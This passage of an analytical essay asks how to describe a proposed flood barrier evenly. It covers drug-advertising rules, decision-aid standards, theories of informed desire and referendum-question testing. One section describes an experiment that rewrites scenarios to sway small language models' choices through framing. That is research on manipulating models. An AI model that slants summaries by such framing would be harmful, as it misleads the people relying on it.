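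The planning office has to know the weights before it can write the leaflet, but weighing the effects is what it was asking the resident to do. Anyone who had the weights could add them up and would not need the leaflet. The resident could also find the verdict by counting words, since the costs take up 110 and the benefit 100, which makes the answer no. A neighbour whose own house floods might value the protection at 20 and the costs at −2, −2 and −1, and would need a leaflet with 168 of its 210 words on flooding. If the office prints one leaflet for everybody and uses its own weights, the space given to each effect will reflect the office's own verdict.

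A weaker version avoids this objection, because facts of the same kind can be ranked without deciding how many fishing jobs are worth one home. A risk of flooding 500 homes should come before an equally likely risk of flooding five, and the loss of a park bench shouldn't have a bigger heading than the loss of a street. Almost everyone would accept these rankings, whatever they think of the barrier, but the rankings rule out only the worst distortions.

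### Like treatment for like facts

The least demanding measure only asks the describer to be consistent. Let k(a) stand for the features of fact a that are relevant to its prominence, such as how many people it affects, how likely it is, when it would happen and how good the evidence is. Then:

**If k(a) = k(b), facts a and b get the same prominence, whichever side they favour.**

A writer can often check for balanced emphasis by imagining a fact reversed. If the office would put "creates 60 fishing jobs" on the front page, it should put "ends 60 fishing jobs" there too. If it illustrates the floods with a family's story, it should do the same for the demolitions. The yearly and thirty-year figures should cover the same periods for both futures.

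This measure has the great advantage of needing no weights, but it gives little guidance when facts are unlike. It can't determine how much room a four-point fall in flood risk deserves beside 200 homes. A describer can also comply with it and still slant the leaflet by choosing a convenient general rule. If the office puts effects that are certain before those that are uncertain, the homes, the jobs and the harbour come first, because floods are a matter of chance. If it starts with whatever affects the most people, flood protection probably comes first. Both rules treat like facts alike, so an office that may choose between them after seeing the facts can still get the order it wants. The town would do better to settle on a rule before anyone knows which side it helps.

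### Fair balance in drug advertising

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation *21 CFR Part 202* requires prescription drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between a drug's effectiveness and its side effects and other risks. An advertisement meets this requirement if its account of the risks is "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims about effectiveness or safety, even if the two differ in length.

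The regulation covers layout in more detail than most statements of principle do. An advertisement may be misleading if the risks are much less prominent or readable than the benefits, taking into account typography, contrast, headlines, paragraphing and white space. It may also be misleading if it repeats the benefits so often that a separate passage on the risks gets too little emphasis. Advertisers can't correct a misleading passage by adding a short true statement elsewhere. On television and radio, the voice reading the main risks must be at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pace. Television advertisements must also show the risks as text on screen, without sounds or pictures likely to make them harder to understand.

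The grey column on the back of the town's leaflet would probably fail this standard. But the FDA rule is meant for companies that want to sell drugs, so it stops them from playing down risks but not from playing down benefits. A town that uses the unanimity rule needs protection against both, because an opponent could stop the barrier with a leaflet that puts the flood figures in the grey column.

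Good evidence on how often advertisers comply is hard to find. In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was sending drug companies thousands of warnings and about 100 letters ordering them to stop using deceptive advertisements. It said that it had once sent more than a hundred warning letters a year, but sent only one in 2023 and none in 2024. Because these figures measure enforcement, the drop could mean either that companies were complying more or that the FDA had stopped checking, though the FDA attributes it to its own lax enforcement.

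The same announcement cites a 2024 review for the claim that every pharmaceutical post on social media highlighted benefits, while only 33% mentioned possible harms. It adds that people and organisations who break the fair-balance guidelines post 88% of advertisements for top-selling drugs. The review doesn't support the second claim. According to MediaPost's *FDA Warns Drug Companies Over Ad Disclosures*, the review describes a 2012 study of YouTube in which 88% of the advertisements came from people or organisations that were not drug companies and "did not necessarily" follow the guidelines. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show how many advertisements were unbalanced.

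Regulators have since moved in two directions. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* (2026) reports that the FDA, in its letters, increasingly judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on consumers. The agency also plans to require more text. A broadcast advertisement can now state the major risks and tell viewers where to find the full label. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising* describes a plan to require these advertisements to include every side effect on the label, with a formal proposal expected in December 2026. That would take several minutes for most drugs. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, warn that the change could amount to a ban on drug advertising and could make the advertisements hard for many people to understand.

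The second objection applies equally to the barrier. If a presenter reads out the thirty small nuisances in the same tone as the 200 homes, the homes become one item in thirty-one, and adding true facts has made the most important drawback less prominent. A standard for emphasis therefore has to let the describer put some material facts ahead of others, even though a describer can abuse that freedom.

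### Balance in patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that helps someone choose between treatments. Its purpose is closer to the town's than that of an advertisement, because the people who write it are supposed to have no favourite. *Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options*, from IPDAS, the international collaboration that sets standards for these aids, defines balance as presenting the options and their good and bad features completely and neutrally, in content, format and display. The aim is to help patients understand the options without pushing them towards any one.

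That is a fair statement of the goal but a poor test, because nearly any display sways someone a little. A later review by the same collaboration, *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, examined 40 articles and reported little clarity about what balance is or how to determine it.

The current standards deal with this partly by breaking balance into smaller tasks. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, describe how 202 voters from 26 countries agreed on them. A change needed 66% support in each of four groups: patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers. Presenting good and bad features in a balanced way is an essential requirement. The more specific advice is mostly optional:

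- put the benefits and harms of the options side by side
- give chances both ways, such as survival and death rates
- use the same scales, denominators and periods for every option
- show that undecided patients found the aid balanced.

The first three apply the principle that similar facts should be treated alike. A clerk could check them without having a view on which treatment is better.

The standards also address how to weigh the effects. To count as a decision aid, a document must include either a question about which features matter most to the patient or a description of what it is like to live with the consequences. The first leaves the weighing to the patient. A flood leaflet could do the same by ending with a short exercise in which residents score each effect before they vote, which would also bring every effect to mind at least once. The second allows vividness, reasonably, since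 a patient who has never had a colostomy learns something from an account of living with one. To be consistent, the describer of the barrier would include two accounts of the same length, one from a family that has been flooded and one from a family that lost its home to a similar scheme, and explain how they were chosen.

In the new version, however, the voters moved describing the uncertainty around probabilities from the essential list to the optional one. A decision aid can now meet all the essential requirements while giving "1%" without "between 0.5% and 3%". Leaving out the range may be reasonable for ordinary treatments with good trial evidence, but it would be a mistake for the barrier, where the range can reverse the decision.

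An aid on an approved list may also fall short. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, took 20 aids at random from the collaboration's list and drew each one as a decision tree, with a branch for every choice and outcome. Twelve had branches that the text never discussed, and six had logically ambiguous wording. Many offered a choice between two options when more existed, sometimes by lumping several different courses together as "do not take". The sample is small and the results are preliminary, but the last fault is important because describing two options evenly doesn't help much if others are left out. Residents who are asked whether or not to build a barrier may compare it only with doing nothing, when the town could also raise the quay or move the lowest street.

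### Rules for AI systems

AI companies have rules on emphasis for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says a model should not deliberately create a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. The model may still choose what to emphasise out of compassion, so long as it doesn't mislead. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, treats selective emphasis as one way a model could steer a user towards an agenda. It also says models should give different views attention in proportion to their support and relevance.

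Giving each view space in proportion to its support works well for factual disputes. If nearly all the engineers think the gates will hold, a summary should make that plain and not give a lone dissenter half the page. This doesn't help with the homes and the floods, because the evidence for both may be excellent and the disagreement is about which matters more. A ban on deliberate slanting would not catch a model that slants a summary unintentionally, by reproducing the emphasis of the documents it learned from or is summarising.

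### An experiment on language models

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effect of emphasis when the facts stay fixed. They tested language models, not people, so the results bear most directly on plans to have AI systems evaluate futures. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each choice also appears with the labels swapped, to guard against a preference for whichever option comes first.

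The researchers recorded which option a model chose, then had other models rewrite the text in favour of the option it had rejected. They used three types of framing:

- **Value-tinted narration** rewrites the scenario to draw attention to a value that supports the rejected option, such as security or care for others, without naming the value.
- **Temporal slice** describes the rejected option in terms of the coming days or weeks and the chosen option in terms of months or years.
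- **Narrative vividness** turns the rejected option into an action scene and leaves the chosen one alone. For example, "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

For comparison, they paraphrased the texts without favouring either option. The table gives the share of decisions that changed under each framing, with the share that changed under paraphrase in brackets. Each decision was the majority of ten answers.

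| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

These small models changed about a fifth of their decisions in response to paraphrase alone, so framing can't account for all of the 36–47% they changed under value-tinted narration. The excess is between 15 and 26 percentage points, which is still large. Vividness changed no more decisions than paraphrase did in any of the three models. The averages for temporal framing hide a good deal of variation between domains. In medical triage, Llama changed 78.8% of its decisions under temporal framing and 42.2% under paraphrase, but in moral dilemmas the figures were 11.5% and 15.5%. Urgency is central to triage, so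 Llama may have treated the words "right now" as medical information there.

The framings always pushed against the model's first choice, while the paraphrases pushed in no particular direction. The results therefore show how far someone could sway these models by deliberately slanting a description, and they probably overstate the effect of ordinary differences in emphasis.

All three models are small and old by current standards. Hwang and colleagues found the same ranking of the three framings in GPT-4o mini and a small Gemini model, but those are not current either.

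### Did the facts stay the same?

The conclusion that emphasis caused the changes depends on whether the rewriting preserved the facts. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored every rewritten text from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it kept the facts, whether the framing was noticeable, whether it avoided open advocacy, and whether it read naturally. To pass, a text needed at least 3 on facts and advocacy and at least 2 on the others. A text could score 3 on facts even if one or two peripheral details had been added or removed. The model was also instructed to expect value-laden words and not to mark them down.

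Three human annotators broadly agreed with the judge, though less on whether the facts were preserved (a rank correlation of 0.62) than on the other criteria (0.75 to 0.81).

Hwang and colleagues print one example of each framing, all with perfect scores. The value-tinted example concerns killing a child to prevent a disaster. The original first says that the sacrifice "could prevent" the disaster, but its next sentence says that the action would undoubtedly stop it. The framed version therefore adds no certainty when it calls the sacrifice a "guaranteed path".

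Other changes are harder to excuse because they alter the facts presented, not only the emphasis. The framed version calls the sacrifice "the one action" that will work, while the original doesn't say whether there are alternatives. Whether alternatives exist is surely material, because killing a child is much harder to defend if something else would work. The framed version also describes the disaster as certain, while the original refers only to "a future disaster that might extinguish human civilization". Finally, the framed version omits the cost to the child's family, which the original mentions.

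The temporal example has a similar fault. In the original, a politician can spend money on the community's "immediate needs", such as food and shelter, but in the framed version the money goes to its "enduring needs", which is a different use of the money. In the vividness example, a clerk who "hands" a judge an alert now "snaps" it into the judge's hands, and the legal situation stays essentially the same. The vividness example therefore preserves the facts best, but vividness is also the framing that had no effect beyond paraphrase.

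Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is among more than 700,000 rewritten texts, but the average scores suggest that it isn't rare. Value-tinted texts that passed the filter averaged 4.44 for preserving the facts. Since the scores were whole numbers and the lowest pass was 3, at least 28% of these texts must have scored below 5, meaning that they had altered some detail even by the judge's lenient standard. The minimum for the other two framings is about 3–4%. Changed facts probably account for some of the 15 to 26 points, but the share can't be calculated from the published figures.

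A stricter filter would list every claim in the original, along with qualifiers such as "might" and "only", and reject any rewrite that added, dropped or strengthened a claim. The same check would be useful for the town's leaflets, because changing "the barrier will protect the town" to "only the barrier will protect the town" adds the claim that nothing else will.

Hwang and colleagues also tested remedies. Instructing the models to evaluate objectively raised the overall share of changed decisions from 22–32% to 51–53%. This is weak evidence that such instructions strengthen the effect of framing, because about half the answers to a two-way question would change if the second answer had nothing to do with the first, and the researchers note that the instructions also shift the models' original answers. Their own method, which adds a prompt about core values and adjusts the model's internal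 activity, lowered the share to 13–21%. That makes decisions more consistent but doesn't show that they are better, since a model that approved every plan would also be consistent under any framing.

### Testing emphasis on readers

There is less evidence from people, but it suggests that prominence alone can matter. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one-sided AI summaries shifted attitudes even though the opposing facts were on the same page. Some of the material was false, but missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the effect. People often read an AI summary first and may read nothing else, so whatever it mentions first gets a prominence it didn't have in the source documents.

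The decision-aid standards recommend asking undecided patients whether the information seems balanced, and readers of a description of a possible future could be asked the same. But Wang and colleagues found that people underestimate how much AI summaries have influenced them. Readers can probably spot a missing subject or an insulting tone more reliably than they can report how a headline affected their vote.

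A better check is to compare the verdicts of residents who read different versions of the description. The town could print two leaflets with the same sentences in a different order, one starting with the floods and the other with the homes, and give each to a random group of 500 residents. Suppose 58% of the first group approve of the barrier and 49% of the second. The nine-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The order of the sentences would then be enough to decide the vote, and the town would know this before voting. It could test length, photographs and the period covered in the same way. The acceptable gap depends on how strict the standard is meant to be.

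Even if the town can't get rid of the gap, it can print half the leaflets in each order and send them out at random, so that the describer can't exploit the gap. Each resident would still read only one order, and some would vote differently because of it. The experiment also doesn't show which group's verdict to trust. The fair figure might be 58%, 49% or something else, and the town can't call either leaflet slanted without knowing what an unslanted one looks like.

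## Whether any way of presenting the facts is the correct one

When the town tested its two leaflets, 58% of residents approved of the barrier if the leaflet put the floods first and 49% if it put the homes first. One family of philosophical theories holds that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. On that view, the correct leaflet would seem to be the one that brings residents closest to the verdict they would reach with full information.

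The theories start from the fact that people often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Her desire would probably change if she knew, and the changed desire looks like a better guide to what is good for her. The same reasoning suggests that a resident's informed verdict on the barrier should count for more than an uninformed one. But a resident has to receive the information in some form, and the form may affect the verdict.

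### Brandt's repeated and vivid facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would still have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) describes this procedure in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of their day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. They repeatedly and vividly picture every piece of this information that would have a specific effect on their desires. Brandt calls this "value-free reflection" because it uses only facts and logic to change what the person wants. Loeb (1995) sums it up as maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic.

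Suppose a resident dreads the barrier because the only sea wall they have heard of collapsed. Every day for a month, they picture how the engineers would build this one and how rarely such walls fail. If the dread fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense. If the resident pictures the demolition of Chapel Row just as often and still minds it, that aversion is rational.

Repetition may do more than inform, though. Someone who pictures a flooded kitchen every morning might stop caring about floods out of boredom. Under the rules on drug advertising, repeating a benefit too often can make an advertisement misleading, whereas in Brandt's theory repetition is part of the cure for irrational desires. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper discusses how vulnerable desires are to this kind of deconditioning. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the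 extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that "would actually" still refers to a hypothetical, so Brandt has not distinguished desires that would fade from ones that conceivably could.

That seems too harsh. Sugar would actually dissolve in a cup of tea even if nobody ever puts it there, which is different from saying that it conceivably might. But a claim about what would happen needs a definite procedure. Picturing a fact twenty times could leave a person with different desires than picturing it two thousand times, and "repeatedly" covers both.

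### One fact in several forms

"Vividly" is even less specific. Take the fact that a severe flood would put at least 40 centimetres of water into the houses on the lowest streets. A resident could read that sentence, look at a photograph of their own street with a line drawn at the right height, or watch a film of a family carrying wet carpets out of such a house. An older resident might remember a flood from childhood. Each represents the fact accurately and could be vivid, but they would probably not move people equally. If they don't, either one form is correct or the resident has several "rational" desires, depending on which form they use.

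The most promising candidate for a correct form is one that makes all the facts equally vivid. Miyazono quotes a principle from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, that the effects of a desire increase in proportion to how vividly a person senses or imagines things they associate with its object. As a rough model of a verdict, let wᵢ be the value that a resident places on effect i of the barrier, and mᵢ the vividness with which they picture it:

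**total = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ**

The resident approves if the total is above zero. If every m is the same, its size doesn't affect the decision, because doubling the vividness of everything doubles the total without changing its sign. A resident who values flood protection at 10 and the costs at −4, −4 and −3 would reject the barrier after either a dry leaflet or a gripping film, as long as each made the flood protection and the costs equally vivid. Unequal vividness can change the decision. If this resident pictures the flood protection a fifth more vividly than the costs, the total rises from −1 to 1 and the resident approves.

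However, it is hard to say what equal vividness would be. A director can film a flood or a demolition, but not a fall in yearly risk from 5% to 1%, because any one film has to show either a wet street or a dry one. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* reports the doubts of the philosopher Amy Kind, who thinks that vividness is too poorly understood to explain much about imagination. For example, novels usually stir more emotion than philosophers' thought experiments do, but the available accounts of vividness don't make clear how imagining novels more vividly would explain this. Without a better account, the town has no way to check that two pages are equally vivid.

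Giving residents every form at once doesn't solve the problem either. They would still go through the sentence, the photograph and the film in some order, and they might remember the last one longest.

Some of the difference between forms is a difference in information. A resident who has never been flooded might learn from the film that a house takes months to dry out. To test for this, the town could show the film to a randomly chosen group, wait a month, and then ask that group and one that never saw the film to judge the plain leaflet. If people learned something from the film that matters to them, the two groups' judgments should still differ. If their judgments no longer differ, even though the viewers remember what the film contained, its effect probably came from the feelings it aroused at the time.

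This would not show that the feelings were a mistake. Someone who knows that a flood would ruin their neighbour's house, but feels nothing about it when reading a leaflet, may be the one judging badly. Brandt's definition favours the vivid version and most guidance on official leaflets favours the calm one, but neither preference follows from the facts about the barrier.

### An adviser who knows everything

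Peter Railton instead defines a person's good as what they would want their actual self to want if they considered their situation while "fully and vividly informed" about it and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to their ends. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts.

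The extra step, from what the informed self wants to what it wants for the actual self, is useful because the two can differ. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It is good for this person to look up when the film starts. Their fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up, but would still advise the actual person to do so.

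Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an ideal adviser cannot want people to have a desire that would be irrational for them. Whether a desire would be rational depends on how the person could come to have it, so what the adviser can reasonably want for someone is limited by the information it could reliably convey to them. On this view, the choice of presentation matters even when the adviser knows the facts about the barrier directly and doesn't need a leaflet.

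Suppose a resident's informed self knows that the barrier would be good for the resident, but only because of a subtle interaction between the tides and the drains that takes 4,000 pages to explain. On Shemmer's argument, the informed self can't simply want the resident to want the barrier. It has to consider whether what the resident could learn from a leaflet, a conversation or a course in hydrology would make that desire reasonable. A theory that was supposed to depend only on the facts must therefore also address how to present them.

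*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes Loeb, who has a different worry about the adviser. Loeb argues that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that its motivations, even those concerning the actual person, may have no bearing on that person's good. A resident who had in mind every past storm and the inner life of every neighbour would be very unusual, and it isn't obvious why the real resident should defer to them.

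### Lives that one person cannot compare

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of a person's possible lives, including their point of view in each. Rosati argues that this ideal fails in two ways, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review.

The first argument assumes that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts people when a friend freely points out their faults. But an actual person who lacks empathy may not care about anything this adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would like it.

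This matters for descriptions because a film about the families on Quay Street might make an indifferent resident care about them. One could say that the film informed the resident of something they had missed, or that it turned them into a different sort of person before they voted. Rosati's argument gives some support to the second reading. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) replies to Rosati's related argument that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu would count a person's ideals among their motivations. If the indifferent resident already wishes to be a better neighbour, the film may be helping them judge by a standard they already hold.

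Rosati's second argument is that the idea of the adviser is incoherent. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness changes a person's tastes, as choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. A normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a personality so changeable that the adviser would have no standpoint of its own from which to prefer one.

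Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. As Muehlhauser and his co-author explain, Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, so a report of such a life would not be enough. He also holds that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias, so an adviser who lived the lives one after another would bring the effects of the first into the second.

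The best remedy Sobel finds is for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside a hundred others may be very unlike living it, so the adviser may still be unable to judge it properly. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Even a sane adviser who had known near-perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after a severe brain injury. Finally, a person's outlook changes with age, so there would be a different adviser for each moment, and the advisers could disagree.

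If Sobel's first claim is right, some futures are impossible to describe well enough for anyone to judge them. The barrier can probably be described well enough, because many residents have been flooded or have had to move house, and the others can ask them about it. A plan to turn the fishing town into a resort over fifty years would be a harder case, because its main effect might be on what people there enjoy and admire. Someone could accurately describe the grandchildren as content with hotel work and uninterested in boats. A fisherman might find that sad and the grandchildren might not, and a fuller description would not settle who was right.

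Living a life doesn't guarantee that someone will judge it well either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88, wrote that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he wouldn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. A plain report on addiction may be a better basis for the decision than experiencing it. So experience can't be the one correct way to present the facts, although it may be the only way to learn some of them.

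### Theories that ask for less information

Norlin thinks that Rosati shows less than the second argument claims, because the difficulties in imagining an all-knowing adviser don't prove that such an adviser is impossible. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. A theory that required people to know all they are capable of knowing could avoid these arguments, and Rosati might accept it. Rosati's own account of how a person's good must connect with what they care about refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

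Norlin compares theories of this kind with the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. People agree well enough that daylight is the condition for judging a colour, but no way of presenting a flood barrier is accepted as the standard for judging it.

Fumagalli defends the less demanding theories in more detail, by separating three views about which preferences make a person better off when satisfied:

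| Theory | Preferences that count |
|---|---|
| Actual | Those the person happens to have |
| Informed | Those the person can form from accurate information and considered judgement |
| Ideal | Those the person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities |

Fumagalli accepts that the critics have cast doubt on the actual and ideal versions, but argues that the informed version survives. It allows a preference to count even if the person is neither completely informed nor perfectly consistent. Information comes in degrees, and how much a person needs for their preference to count may vary with the person and the choice. Approving a barrier, for example, requires more information than choosing a sandwich.

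This is a sensible retreat, and it means nobody has to live a thousand lives. But it makes the theory less useful for choosing between the town's leaflets. Both leaflets contain the same accurate and complete facts, and residents could think carefully about either, so the 58% and the 49% may both consist of informed preferences. Fumagalli lists an objection from the economist Robert Sugden that even informed preferences may depend on the context in which people choose. Where they do, a theory of welfare that accepts informed preferences still needs a rule for which context counts.

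### Approval under every permitted form

The unanimity rule requires that people would approve under every permitted way of presenting the facts. If residents would approve of the barrier after reading the text, after seeing the photographs and after watching the film, nobody has to decide which of these is best.

The unanimity rule works better as a rule for approving plans than as a definition of what is good for someone. If a resident wants the barrier after seeing the film but rejects it after reading the text, a definition that required every presentation to agree would leave open whether the barrier is good for that resident. A rule for approval can stop the plan without settling that question. Muehlhauser and his co-author make a similar distinction when they discuss coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI system should act on what people would want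 if they knew more and thought faster. They argue that a theory that defines value has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough to be useful.

The essay handles disagreement through a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths, and some of these versions would then vote and trade with each other. No version would need to live every life, so amnesia would be unnecessary. A town could likewise give the text, the photographs and the film one vote each. But the result would depend on how many votes each kind of presentation had. Armstrong's averages have the same weakness, which the unanimity rule avoids.

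Muehlhauser and crazy88 worry that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a parliament with members chosen at random from those lives could produce "a vote by the mad". A parliament could outvote one or two insane members, but under the unanimity rule, a single presentation that frightened people out of approving anything would block every plan. Giving up the search for the correct presentation therefore makes it more important to decide which ones to permit.

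The standards for accuracy, completeness and balance rule out many of the worst cases, such as a film that shows the demolitions and never mentions the floods. They don't obviously rule out a complete and even-handed film with mournful music throughout, or a good leaflet that officials read aloud to residents at three in the morning. Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions" would exclude the night-time reading and perhaps the music. But if the town barred everything distressing, it would also bar an honest account of losing a home, which ought to distress people somewhat.

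How much distress is too much is a value judgement. Critics have made the same complaint about theories of informed desire. Fumagalli quotes McQuillin and Sugden's argument that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are themselves normative ideas. "Permitted presentation" is also a normative idea, and the unanimity rule can't define it, because the rule applies only after someone has decided what belongs in R.

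Before it has a plan to show residents, the town could ask them which kinds of presentation they would accept as a basis for their decision. The wording of that question could affect the answers, but neither supporters nor opponents of the barrier would know which answers would help them. Residents might readily agree to allow photographs and forbid music but remain divided about films. If they then approved the barrier both with and without a film, that division wouldn't matter. If they rejected it only with the film, the town would have to decide whether the film had helped them understand what they would lose or had only upset them.

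## Who certifies that a description is faithful

A certifier has to apply these standards to the town's leaflet and decide whether residents may base a vote on it. The planning office could certify its own leaflet, but it wants the barrier built. The other candidates are independent commissions, courts, auditors, the plan's opponents, the residents and AI systems. Each sees different evidence and has a different stake in the verdict.

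### Testing referendum questions in Britain

The UK Parliament's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body, to publish its views on the "intelligibility" of a proposed referendum question. Ministers and Parliament don't have to follow its advice. The Commission interprets "intelligibility" broadly. Under the guidelines it applied to the question for Wales's 2011 referendum on law-making powers, a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

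The Commission gets much of its evidence by asking voters. In Wales, interviews showed that some people thought the referendum might give the Welsh Assembly the power to raise taxes. Nothing in the draft corrected them, so the Commission suggested adding that the Assembly could not make laws on tax, whatever the result. An expert checking the draft for errors could easily have missed this problem, because the draft contained no false statement about tax. Readers' mistaken assumptions can show which facts are material. The Commission did not have time to test all of its redraft.

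For Scotland's 2014 referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos tested it for the Electoral Commission in late 2012, through 203 in-depth interviews and ten focus groups. According to its report, *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, participants found the question clear, but people on both sides thought that "Do you agree" might lead voters towards a yes. They expected this to affect only people who were very undecided or "easily led". Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted the change, though it had previously refused to promise to follow the Commission's advice, as the Scottish Constitutional Futures Forum points out.

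The participants may have underestimated how much wording matters. *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (Ashcroft, 2013) reports polls in which support for independence was 41%, 39% or 33%, depending on the wording. The lowest figure came from a question that also named staying in the United Kingdom as the alternative. Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, had attacked the proposed question from the start. The polls did not include the wording that Ipsos recommended, so they don't show how much the change mattered. The Commission's interviews couldn't show this either, because asking people whether a question seems biased doesn't measure how it affects votes.

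The question on membership of the European Union took longer to settle. In 2013, the Electoral Commission objected to a draft asking whether the United Kingdom "should be" a member, partly because some voters did not know it already was one, as The Irish Times' *Some British voters do not know they are in EU* reported. The Commission suggested two replacements, and the government's 2015 bill used one: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?"

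The Electoral Commission (2015) then tested this wording in five focus groups and 89 interviews, and consulted campaigners and language experts. People understood the question, but some thought it biased because it named only one option and made "yes" the answer for keeping things as they were. The Commission did not think the question significantly leading, but was more worried that people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "yes" and "no" with the two options. Ministers accepted the change, and voters answered the new question in 2016.

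The Commission had no obvious stake in the result, but campaigners could influence its evidence. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, the constitutional scholars Renwick and Hazell point out that many members of the public sent the Commission responses resembling the official submission of UKIP, a party that wanted to leave. Labour made no submission. The Commission said it had taken the responses into account while recognising that they might not represent the public. The scholars also observe that "leave" works better as a campaign slogan than "remain", which a marketing specialist might have noticed.

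Kenneth Armstrong, a professor of European law, objected that "leave" was ambiguous. Someone choosing it might expect a clean break, but a negotiated withdrawal could keep many EU rules in force. The Commission had presented the two options more equally, but it could not say what leaving would involve because nobody had negotiated the terms yet. A town certifying a leaflet about the barrier would have to do much more than approve one fair question.

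Even requiring plain language may influence the result. *Yes, No, or No Idea?* (Wayne, 2024) summarises research finding that ballot measures win more support when they are written in common words instead of jargon. This doesn't justify writing leaflets in jargon, but a certifier can slightly favour approval just by making a proposal easier to read.

### Elected authors and deferential courts

In California, the attorney general, an elected politician, writes the official title and summary for each ballot measure. Voters who object can challenge them in court before the state prints its voter guide.

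California's Proposition 39 of 2026 would have required people to show government identification when voting in person, or to give the last four digits of an identification number when voting by post. KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026) reports that while supporters were collecting signatures, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, used the title "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements." The title for the ballot was "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification."

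Supporters sued, arguing that the measure would stop officials from counting some ballots without stopping anyone from voting. In August the Sacramento County Superior Court upheld the new title in *Californians for Voter ID v. Weber* (2026), reasoning that voting includes having one's vote counted. The court could order a change only on clear and convincing proof that the title was false, misleading or contrary to the election code. It considered the earlier title irrelevant, since the law allows the two titles to differ and there are always many ways to describe a measure.

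That may be a correct reading of the law, but it leaves the attorney general a lot of power. A court that examines one title at a time could approve both titles, and the attorney general would still choose which one voters saw. Under the unanimity rule, the measure would have to win approval under each title if both were admissible.

Nobody knows how much the title mattered. An early count had 58.6% against the measure and 41.4% in favour (Riquelmy, *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*). The measure's sponsor partly blamed the title, according to KALW's *Voter ID ballot measure falls short* (2026), while political scientists pointed to President Trump's support for the measure and to worries about turning away eligible voters. The state would have had to print each title on a random half of the ballots to separate the title's effect from these other causes.

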